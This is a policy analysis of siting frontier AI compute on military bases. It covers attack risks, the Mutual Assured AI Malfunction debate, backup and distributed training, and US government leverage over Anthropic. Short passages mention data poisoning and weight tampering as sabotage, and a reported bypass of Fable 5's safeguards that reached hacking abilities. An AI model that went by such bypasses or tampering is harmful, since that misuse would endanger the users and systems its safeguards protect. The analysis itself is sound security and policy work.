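Moving a cluster to a base doesn't change its military value if its customers stay the same. The value rises if the Army takes a share of the compute, or if an enemy expects the Army to take over the rest in a crisis. A base also has other things worth attacking. Blue Grass and Tooele, two of the nine sites in the November request, store conventional ammunition, and an enemy trying to cut American supplies might attack them even if it had no interest in AI.

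The risk to civilians varies from base to base. At Dugway, in the Utah desert, an attacker could hit the data centre without killing many residents. An attack there would do less harm, but it would also face weaker legal and political objections. The proposed plot at Fort Bliss lies beside homes, so an attack there would endanger more people, and their presence might not discourage an enemy already bombing the base.

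A military base deters attack most clearly by raising the retaliation an attacker would expect, because an attack on a base is an attack on the armed forces. This advantage over a private site would be large abroad, where a government might treat damage to a company's warehouse as a commercial loss. It is smaller at home, since a missile strike on a private campus in Indiana would also be an attack on the United States. Even a cyberattack might be risky for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one.

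A state site would also be better defended, though mainly against weaker weapons. Data-centre operators use fences and cameras to keep out people on foot, but cooling units and generators stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by Kahn, says an attacker could shut down a whole site by disabling only some of its cooling units. Operators can protect this equipment with screens and nets, but aviation law generally forbids them to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission. Soldiers can get that permission more easily and already have some of the weapons. They could do much less against a large missile attack, and UNIDIR notes that the largest data centres, often the size of small cities, are hard to hide and extremely expensive to defend.

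The Gulf strikes are weak evidence about whether sites in the American interior would be attacked. The UAE is across the water from Iran, within range of cheap drones, and Iran was already fighting states that had killed its leader. An attacker outside the United States would need long-range missiles or bombers to hit Utah, and the Americans might mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war. The Amazon sites also served banks and shops, and nothing suggests that Iran bombed them to delay a frontier model.

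Distance from an adversary gives less protection against drones launched from nearby. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents launched small drones from trucks near several Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The drones flew over the bases' guards and destroyed bombers on the ground.

These effects are probably small and may cancel out for a purely commercial tenant with its own power supply on a remote American base. A tenant that shares buildings or electricity with the Army is at greater risk, because in a war with a major power it could lose its cluster to an attack that the enemy would have made even if the cluster weren't there.

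### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival might also attack a cluster in peacetime because of what it could produce later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the standoff created by this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Some analysts fear what would happen if a single state built superintelligence. The state might use it to develop weapons that overcame every rival's nuclear deterrent, or it might lose control of the AI, which might then kill everyone. These analysts argue that rivals won't wait to see which occurs, because either would threaten their survival. Rivals could also sabotage the project, because frontier training needs huge buildings full of chips that depend on power and cooling. Each state therefore has to expect that others will disable its project before it can dominate them. If every government understands this, none will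 try to dominate the others this way, much as fear of retaliation kept the nuclear powers from attacking one another.

The three rank the possible attacks from mildest to most severe. A rival would start with the mildest and escalate only if the milder methods failed. The last column of the table adds what a guarded base would change.

| Rung | Examples | Effect of a guarded base |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading staff messages through a flaw in a phone or chat program | Small if the staff work elsewhere |
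| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data or weights, making chips fail more often | Vetting and isolated networks help, on a base or off it |
| Overt sabotage | Hacking the cooling system or a power plant, deleting code | Much the same |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | Helps against raiders and some drones, much less against missiles |
| Broader hostilities | Striking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Almost none |

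Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could prevent such attacks by burying its data centres. Building underground might take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, adding chips later would be harder still, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Hackers and disloyal employees would remain a danger after it opened.

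Their proposals for keeping the standoff stable include inspections, agreed steps of escalation, and an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres. They compare the last to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

They apply the argument to a national project in which the government would use emergency powers to send chips to a compound in the American desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence first. The compound would be easy to see by satellite, and China could attack it in advance. However, China's reason to attack would be the attempt at dominance, so it would have the same reason if the project were on company land. A leased plot that ran ordinary commercial services would not give China that reason, provided that China could tell the difference.

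### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt that a rival would know when to attack, because AI improves gradually, without an unmistakable event like a missile launch. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a foreign government could hardly monitor the proposed red line, a fleet of AIs doing AI research without people. The final stage of development might also go too fast for the government to respond. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the plan for obtaining them circular, because a state is supposed to threaten to punish a violation that it can't detect without inspections.

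Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that vague threats can deter too. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, yet adversaries still seem unwilling to test the threshold. They also say that in most projections automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The point about vagueness is persuasive, but it does less to show that a government could find out what an isolated cluster was computing, and a site built to keep spies out would make that harder.

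A second dispute concerns the effect of sabotage. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one, so MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A state that believed its survival was at stake might accept the delay. The attacker would then have to threaten something worse, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), makes the related objection that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so even a believable threat may not persuade it to stop.

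Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of attack can be useful even if it deters no one, because it would force an aggressive state to spend money on protection, slow it down, and push it towards less dangerous research methods. This is a weaker claim than the original, which was that the threat would deter every state.

Wildeford and Delaney question whether anyone would carry out the threat. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, particularly if it wasn't sure the attack would work. The United States could strengthen that doubt by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its research progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this alternative risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a dangerous project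 in advance, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. That example became less reassuring in July 2026, when Iran claimed to have destroyed an Amazon data centre in retaliation for an attack on one of its nuclear plants.

MIRI would move the red line to something outsiders can see, such as advanced chip manufacturing or the concentration of compute in data centres. This would make the threat easier to enforce, but a very large cluster could then cross the line regardless of who guarded it or what it was computing.

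### One estimate of the odds

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) into three claims. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it launches attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60%. If both hold, he sees a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what would happen.

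The figures are one analyst's judgement, and the result is sensitive to them. If each claim were 80% likely, the result would be 51%, and at 50% each it would be 12.5%. Delaney notes that the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

The first two figures matter more than the final result to someone choosing a site, because an attack does its damage whether or not Washington later gives way. Their product is 42%. The chance of a missile strike would be much lower, because Delaney also counts cyberattacks and hired saboteurs, and expects China to be much less likely to use the more violent methods. His estimate covers American AI as a whole and doesn't show how much moving to military land would add to the risk.

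### Remote sites, military bases and SL5

Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race to superintelligence. One is to build data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres built far from cities.

A base can satisfy only part of this advice. Dugway is remote but military, and Fort Bliss, also military, borders El Paso. The Savannah River site, where the Energy Department wants a 1 GW data centre, also processes tritium for American nuclear weapons. If China attacked the power supply of an AI project there, American commanders might have minutes to decide whether the real target was the arsenal. A remote private campus would avoid that confusion.

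Someone who wants the United States to win the AI race might welcome a site shared with the armed forces, because China has more reason to hold back if attacking the chips also means attacking the military. But sharing a site also makes a failure of deterrence more dangerous, so the choice depends on whether deterrence seems more likely to hold or to fail.

Delaney's second policy is to forgo SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. Rivals could then see what an AI project was doing and disable it by hacking if they had to. If SL5 prevented this, a rival that felt threatened might use missiles instead. Strong security would also stop rivals from stealing the model, and Delaney gives China's hope of keeping up, partly through theft, as a reason it might never need to attack.

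The argument assumes that a state that can't hack a data center will bomb it. China might do nothing, since a missile strike on the United States carries risks that a quiet intrusion doesn't. Weak security is also sure to do harm, because a network open to Chinese intelligence is open to other skilled services too. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want better protection of model weights against terrorists and other rogue actors. A developer would have to keep those groups out while leaving a way in for the most capable states, and nobody has shown how to do both reliably.

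Hardening buildings could also provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a heavily fortified project as confirmation of hostile intentions, especially if its owner also refused inspections. Fortification takes years, so a rival would notice the work and might attack before it was finished. Some RAND researchers draw the opposite conclusion. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want to deter conflict by making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

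SL5 security and hardening would pose these problems on company land too. A military base would make them worse if its secrecy rules kept out foreign inspectors, who could otherwise confirm that a well-protected cluster was running commercial services. The Army's plans so far give China little reason for a preventive attack, since no frontier developer has moved its main training to a base. China would have a much stronger reason to attack a buried, closed site that held most of the country's frontier chips.

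## What is lost if one large site fails?

If a country put most of its frontier chips at one site, the damage from losing that site would depend more on what the country kept elsewhere than on what caused the loss. Some of a data centre's data fits on a single drive, but parts of the facility take years to rebuild.

### What a backup can restore

Computing capacity is the hardest thing to replace. Nobody keeps a gigawatt campus idle, so replacement capacity has to be taken from other work. Ordinary data centres usually can't replace the lost capacity, even if they get the chips. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and older buildings can't run them without reconstruction. The amount of computing capacity at risk at a single site is also growing. Epoch AI projects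 that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will increase its computing capacity tenfold by the second quarter of 2028, at a cost of about $86 billion.

Weights are much easier to protect, because two terabytes of them fit on one drive. During training, developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. If last night's checkpoint is in another state, the developer loses one day of training in a fire today. Without an outside copy, the developer has to repeat the whole run. Guarded government sites can lack outside copies too. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, interrupted hundreds of public services and destroyed a store of officials' documents that had no copy elsewhere.

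To keep a service running after its site fails, another site must have spare chips with the model's weights already loaded. If only a stored copy of the weights survives, users must wait until someone finds chips to run it on.

If an intruder tampers with a model, copying it spreads the damage, because every later backup contains the alteration. The owner then needs an older copy and records that show when the tampering began. Even an older copy may not help if the intruder poisoned the training data, because training on the same data would bring the fault back. The amount of poisoned data can be small. Help Net Security cites research in which nearly the same number of poisoned samples corrupted a language model, regardless of the size of its training set.

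| What is lost | What restores it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, power and cooling at another site | A copy of the weights |
| The only copy of the weights | Nothing except a new training run | Spare chips, until they have repeated the run |
| A running service | Spare chips that already hold the weights | A copy in a vault, until someone loads it |
| Trust in the model | An older clean copy, clean data and records of every change | Recent copies, which carry the same tampering |

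These remedies depend on how many places hold chips and weights, and each extra copy of the weights is something else to steal.

### Theft against loss

Adding sites raises the risk of theft but lowers the risk of losing every site. Suppose a country divides its compute equally among n sites, all of which hold the weights. As invented figures, give each site a 5% chance of theft (p) and a 5% chance of destruction (q) over some period, independently of the other sites. The country avoids theft only if every site does, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The chance of losing every site is q^n.

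| Sites | At least one theft | Every site destroyed | At least half the compute destroyed | Expected share of compute destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% | 9.75% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.0006% | 1.4% | 5% |

Dividing the compute equally among four sites doesn't change the average loss, because losses become more frequent but each is only a quarter as large. It does make losing everything at once rare, which a country should value highly if it could live with losing a quarter of its compute but not all of it.

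Most of this gain comes from the second site, which raises the risk of theft by 4.75 percentage points and lowers the risk of total loss by the same amount. A third site raises the risk of theft by another 4.5 points but lowers the risk of total loss by only about 0.24 points. If these were the only two considerations, a third site would be worth building only if total loss were at least 19 times as bad as theft.

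A country can also spread its chips across more sites than its weights, and keep a backup of the weights on an encrypted drive in a distant vault, with the key split among several people. Such a drive should be much harder to steal from than a cluster where engineers work every day. One backup would remove most of the danger of losing the weights while increasing the risk of theft only slightly, but it would not restore service to users.

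The very low figure for losing all four sites assumes that they fail independently, which is false if one cause can disable several sites at once (a common-mode failure). Let c be the chance of a cause that destroys every site, r the chance that a site fails on its own, and n the number of sites. The chance of losing everything is then c + (1 − c)r^n. With c at 1% and r at about 4%, each site still has roughly a 5% chance of destruction, but the chance of losing all four rises to about 1%, about 1,600 times the figure in the table. Adding more sites can't bring it below 1%. Shared causes lower the chance of theft, however. If the same stolen administrator's password would let thieves into either all four sites or none, the chance of theft is 5% rather than 18.5%.

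Splitting one site's security budget across four sites may make each easier to enter. If the chance of theft at each rose to 10%, the chance of at least one theft would be 34%. If the chance of destruction also rose to 10%, the chance of losing all four would still be only 0.01%, but the expected loss of compute would double.

Attackers also choose their targets. A thief who can mount only one serious operation will pick the weakest site, so the risk stays at 5% if all four sites are equally strong, but rises for the whole country if one is neglected. The 18.5% figure better fits a leading intelligence service, which can keep trying at every site. A saboteur will pick the largest site. If that site holds 70% of the compute, one successful attack removes all of that, even if the three smaller sites survive. In a war, several sites are also attacked at once, as in Iran's strikes on Amazon in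 March 2026.

### Failures without an enemy, and shared causes

Power loss is the most obvious shared cause of failure. Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, links chips across several buildings, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, and its first stage has already trained models. Using several buildings protects a developer against a fire in one of them, but a regional blackout could stop them all. Very large sites can also make blackouts more likely, because a grid can't easily absorb a sudden gigawatt rise or fall in demand. Sites on separate grids avoid most of this problem, as long as their power stations don't burn gas from the same pipeline.

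A broken pump or pipe disrupts cooling at only one site, where the chips must shut down quickly or overheat. But if every site runs the same control software, cooling could fail at all of them, because an intruder who learned to disable it at one site could repeat the attack at the others.

Distance between sites does not protect them from a flaw in shared firmware, the low-level software built into chips, switches and power equipment. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. Operators can reduce the risk by updating one site at a time and buying from several suppliers, although using more suppliers gives them more products to check for hidden flaws.

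The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on AI data-centre security in 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley, lists firmware, insiders and silent data corruption (hardware giving wrong results without raising an alarm) among the threats. The draft recommends software that can work around faulty machines and restart from checkpoints. It leaves power, cooling, buildings and staff to a related project, so it offers little guidance on the failures most likely to stop a whole campus.

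An insider can harm several sites if one account gives access to all of them. A single operator is more likely to set up such an account than four competing companies are, so concentrating compute under one operator is dangerous even when the chips are far apart. Requiring two people to approve each sensitive change reduces the danger without breaking up the operator.

A site can close because of an order or a lack of funding even when nothing is wrong with it. A government-owned site depends on money from the legislature. When the US government shut down in October 2025, the nuclear-weapons agency NNSA sent about 1,400 employees home. A tenant at Fort Bliss that pays its own bills would avoid this problem, but the base could still keep its technicians out in an emergency. Private sites can face court orders, regulatory action and opposition from neighbours. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model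 of competition between states from researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, says that a rival could inflame local opposition to data centres and to the power and water projects that supply them.

Spreading chips across several sites protects them from fires better than from political decisions if one authority owns all the sites. A ministry that owned ten sites could close them all in an afternoon, whereas a county court's order normally closes one campus. A single budget dispute could also leave all ten sites unfunded.

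### How long would a country take to recover?

A country that lost many sites to a deliberate attack would start to rebuild at once. One researcher simulated strikes on American and Chinese compute to estimate how long they would delay each state in reaching superintelligence. The simulation assumes that training superintelligence takes a certain amount of "effective compute". This measure counts better software as well as more chips, so a method that halves the computing needed for a result doubles the effective compute of every chip. The researcher used forecasts of chip supply and software progress to find the date when a state would reach the required amount, then removed compute, ran the forecast again and compared the dates.

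| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the target date |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | 50 to 90% of present compute | Small |
| Minimal, supply | The leading chip and chip-packaging factories | Longest delay almost ten times as great, if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Data centres and factories together | Similar longest delay, but later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, then 90% of the new compute each month | Largest |

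Destroying existing compute achieves so little because most of the compute that matters hasn't been built yet. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) uses Epoch AI's estimates of about 20 million AI chips worldwide, doubling roughly every nine months. Suppose one country's stock grew at that rate and an attack destroyed 90% of it. If deliveries continued as planned, the next nine months would bring as many chips as the country had owned before the attack. It would then have 1.1 times its original stock, compared with 2 times without the attack. After another nine months it would have 3.1 times the original, compared with 4, and would be about three months behind schedule.

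Striking the chip factories cuts off deliveries of new chips. An early strike does the most damage, but governments will have little evidence by then that AI is dangerous enough to justify a war. By the time they have that evidence, the defender may already have installed the chips it needs.

No scenario delayed a state by more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. Even a multi-year delay required hitting several dozen targets, each of which might need separate strikes on several halls or power connections.

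The defender can also reallocate compute. In one version of the simulation, the government gives 90% of the surviving compute, and of everything built later, to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses it all for research. This nearly cancels the delay from the medium attack. After an attack on chip supply alone, the leading company could end up with more compute for research than if there had been no attack.

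Physical and institutional concentration have opposite effects on recovery. Putting most of a country's compute at a few guarded campuses would leave an attacker fewer sites to hit. Rebuilding would go faster if a single authority directed the surviving compute, and a government could arrange that even with chips scattered across the country. It would need the legal power to redirect private compute and a plan for doing so. China may concentrate its compute in both ways at once. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that it will pool its scarce chips in clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones.

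These results depend heavily on what happens after the attack. The simulation assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned rate, but investors and insurers might abandon data centres that an enemy had just bombed, and the government would then have to pay. Rapid software progress also accounts for much of the recovery. In the simulation, AI increasingly speeds up AI research, so a state needs less hardware each year. If software improved slowly, lost chips would matter for longer. The attacker hits only compute and its supply chain, which leaves the researchers alive and most of the electricity grid working. Lastly, the results measure the delay to superintelligence and not the disruption to people who use AI services. A bank could still be harmed by losing its AI service even if the national research programme recovered within a year.

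The simulation is fairly reassuring about the loss of one site in peacetime. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's database each hold about half a percent of the world's AI compute on average. The largest hold far more, but still much less than the 50 to 90% whose loss made little difference in the simulation. The loss would be worse for the developer that trains its models at the site, which might fall months behind unaffected competitors.

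### Training across distant sites

Pooling the surviving chips helps only if one project can use them together. When training is split across distant sites, each site usually holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. The sites then combine their results and start the next step from the same updated weights. Other parts of the work are harder to spread out. NVIDIA explains that many leading models need chips to exchange data at every layer, so developers keep that traffic within a tightly connected group and send only the lighter, less frequent traffic further away.

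The distance between sites is manageable if the owner connects them with good cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. Each training step would take about five seconds and the exchange between sites less than a quarter of a second, so the run would take at most 5% longer than on one campus. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

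Companies already split training across sites on a smaller scale. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, dedicated fibre joins its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they can work on one training job. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained by one company at many locations, and xAI's Grok 3 as trained at a single location. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are still developing networks between data centres, and that even optical links can't remove the delay that comes with distance.

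Linking sites this way adds capacity but can make a training run more fragile. All the sites have to finish each step together, and Microsoft's Mark Russinovich says one slow part leaves the rest of the chips idle. With the invented numbers above, a run that needs four sites at once has an 18.5% chance of losing at least one, compared with 5% for a run on a single campus. The remaining sites can restart from a checkpoint, but only after engineers reorganise the job. Epoch AI also counts the links as extra points of failure and expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get enough power for it.

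*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google method that avoids the waiting. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model. In the background, a central program collects pieces of the copies, merges whatever has arrived and sends the result back. When a learner fails, the program leaves it out of the merge and the others continue training. The failed learner catches up when it returns.

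A test of the method simulated breakdowns in a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that less than a minute passed between failures. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of the available chip time on useful training, compared with 58% for conventional training, even with software that continues on the remaining chips after a failure. A model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored about as well under either method.

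This is good evidence that training can survive frequent small breakdowns, but weaker evidence that it can survive the permanent loss of a site, because the simulated chips came back. In a separate experiment closer to that case, Douillard and colleagues let extra learners join a run and leave again, up to three times the original number, without lowering the model's scores. The central program would also have to survive the loss of a site, or engineers would have to restart it from one of the remaining copies. It is uncertain whether the method would work as well for much larger models. Google DeepMind (2026) used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, while DeepSeek-V3, one of the large models that NVIDIA uses as a benchmark, has 671 billion.

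An attack that cut the dedicated fibre would leave the surviving sites with ordinary internet links. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a training run with roughly half the compute of GPT-4 costs about three times as much over connections of 100 megabits per second as it does in one place. He modelled developers who hide from regulators by using many tiny clusters, and most of the waste comes from averaging many separate copies of the model. Training across a few large sites should be less wasteful, but his figures for big runs are extrapolated from smaller experiments. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that such training is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that the groups attempting it are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A government or large company with several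 surviving campuses would already have enough chips.

Google's method also allows different types of chip to train one model, which could limit the damage from a flaw in one supplier's firmware. But it keeps a full copy of the weights at every learner, so spreading the learners over more sites gives thieves more places to steal the weights. If someone tampers with one site, merging could also spread that site's changes to all the other copies. The NIST draft warns that attackers may intercept traffic between data centres.

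Encryption protects that traffic from an eavesdropper, but not from someone who controls a machine at either end. DeepMind's four regions used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 2 gigabits per second, an attacker could copy two terabytes of weights out of a site in a little over two hours. The same transfer would take 185 days at one megabit per second, the rate used earlier to illustrate SL5's cap on outgoing data. A developer that wanted SL5 protection for its best model would probably have to train it at one site and send encrypted checkpoints to a distant vault by courier. It would also have to accept that a fire at the site could stop training until the developer found other chips.

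## Who would decide who may use the models?

If a country lost a large site, somebody would have to decide whose work ran on the remaining chips. Even without a disaster, somebody has to decide who may use frontier compute and the strongest models, because the compute is scarce and the models can be dangerous. When the chips are on a company's own campus, the company mostly makes that decision. A government that hosted the chips would have more influence over it, but the US government already has considerable influence, as its treatment of the AI developer Anthropic in 2026 shows.

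### Where a host could intervene

The table lists six decisions that affect access. It separates the powers the US government has today from those it would gain as a host.

| Decision | Power today | What hosting would add |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating computing time | Only on machines it owns or rents | Little under a land lease, full control if it owned the chips |
| Requiring clearances | For classified work | Passes for everyone who enters the base, and vetting of all users if the site is isolated |
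| Setting terms of use | For its own purchases | Lease terms that could cover the tenant's other customers |
| Putting state work first | Partly, under the Defense Production Act | A reserved share of the computing, and control of the gate |
| Approving foreign customers | Through export controls, though lawyers dispute how far these cover AI models | Exclusions in the lease |
| Classifying a model | Rarely, if a company made it with its own money | A stronger legal basis if the government owned the chips or paid for the work |

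Whoever owns or rents the chips decides who gets computing time, and owning the land under the chips doesn't give the landowner that power. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would choose the customers for all computing capacity outside the Army's share, unless the lease gave the Army a say in choosing them.

At an isolated SL5 site, clearances meant to prevent theft would also determine who could use the model, though they matter little to customers who use a model housed on a base over the internet. Vetting is also slow. Anthropic's facility clearance for Top Secret work took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

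The largest legal effect of hosting could be on classification. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A model that a company trains with its own money on its own chips would normally fall outside this rule, and renting Army land probably wouldn't change that. Officials could much more easily classify a model trained on government chips under a government contract. If they did, everyone without a clearance would lose access.

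### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms of use allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because once Anthropic had supplied a model, it could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

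In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth replied that the department had many other suppliers and that none would ever hold a veto over it.

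On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that it is essential to them.

Amodei refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury and State departments began removing it. The nuclear-weapons agency NNSA sent Anthropic stop-work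 orders.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might do so or otherwise manipulate a product. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war and complained that the company had been hostile in the press. Two days after the memorandum's date, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

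Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress sends challenges under the 2018 law straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the other orders on 26 March and issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused Section 3252. By then the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could access a model already in use. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other opaque AI models, and argued only that it couldn't trust the company. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

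The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

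Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using an old one forever, so Anthropic's restrictions could deny the military a function it needed. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since put its case to the department and lost. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, not at restrictions a supplier states openly. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

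The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it was punishing speech, while the D.C. majority thought it was acting as a customer rejecting a supplier that wouldn't accept an essential term. The majority's explanation fits the removal of Claude from military contracts. It fits less well with Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, or with orders to agencies that had no part in the contract talks, but those orders were not before the D.C. Circuit.

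On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

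At the start of December 2026 the petition was apparently still pending. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader orders, but the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The designation's ban is narrower than the one Hegseth announced in February. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that it applies to a contractor's work for the department once an official writes it into the contract. The contractor may generally still use Claude for unrelated business.

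### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

In June a different department restricted Anthropic's models, and this time ordinary customers lost access. Anthropic had built Fable 5, which it sold to the public, on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Safeguards were supposed to stop Fable 5's users from reaching those abilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company told officials about a way around the safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) says the warning came from Amazon executives and that NSA reviewers shared their concern.

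On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. It did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from others at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted selected "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

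Anthropic objected that the bypass worked only in a narrow case and could draw similar abilities out of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes a security researcher who thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon. The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department the power over remote access that it apparently assumed it already had.

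Under the conditions the department set when it lifted the controls, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to restore the licence requirement. The government gained a continuing role in the release of Anthropic's models without hosting any of the company's chips.

### What hosting would have added

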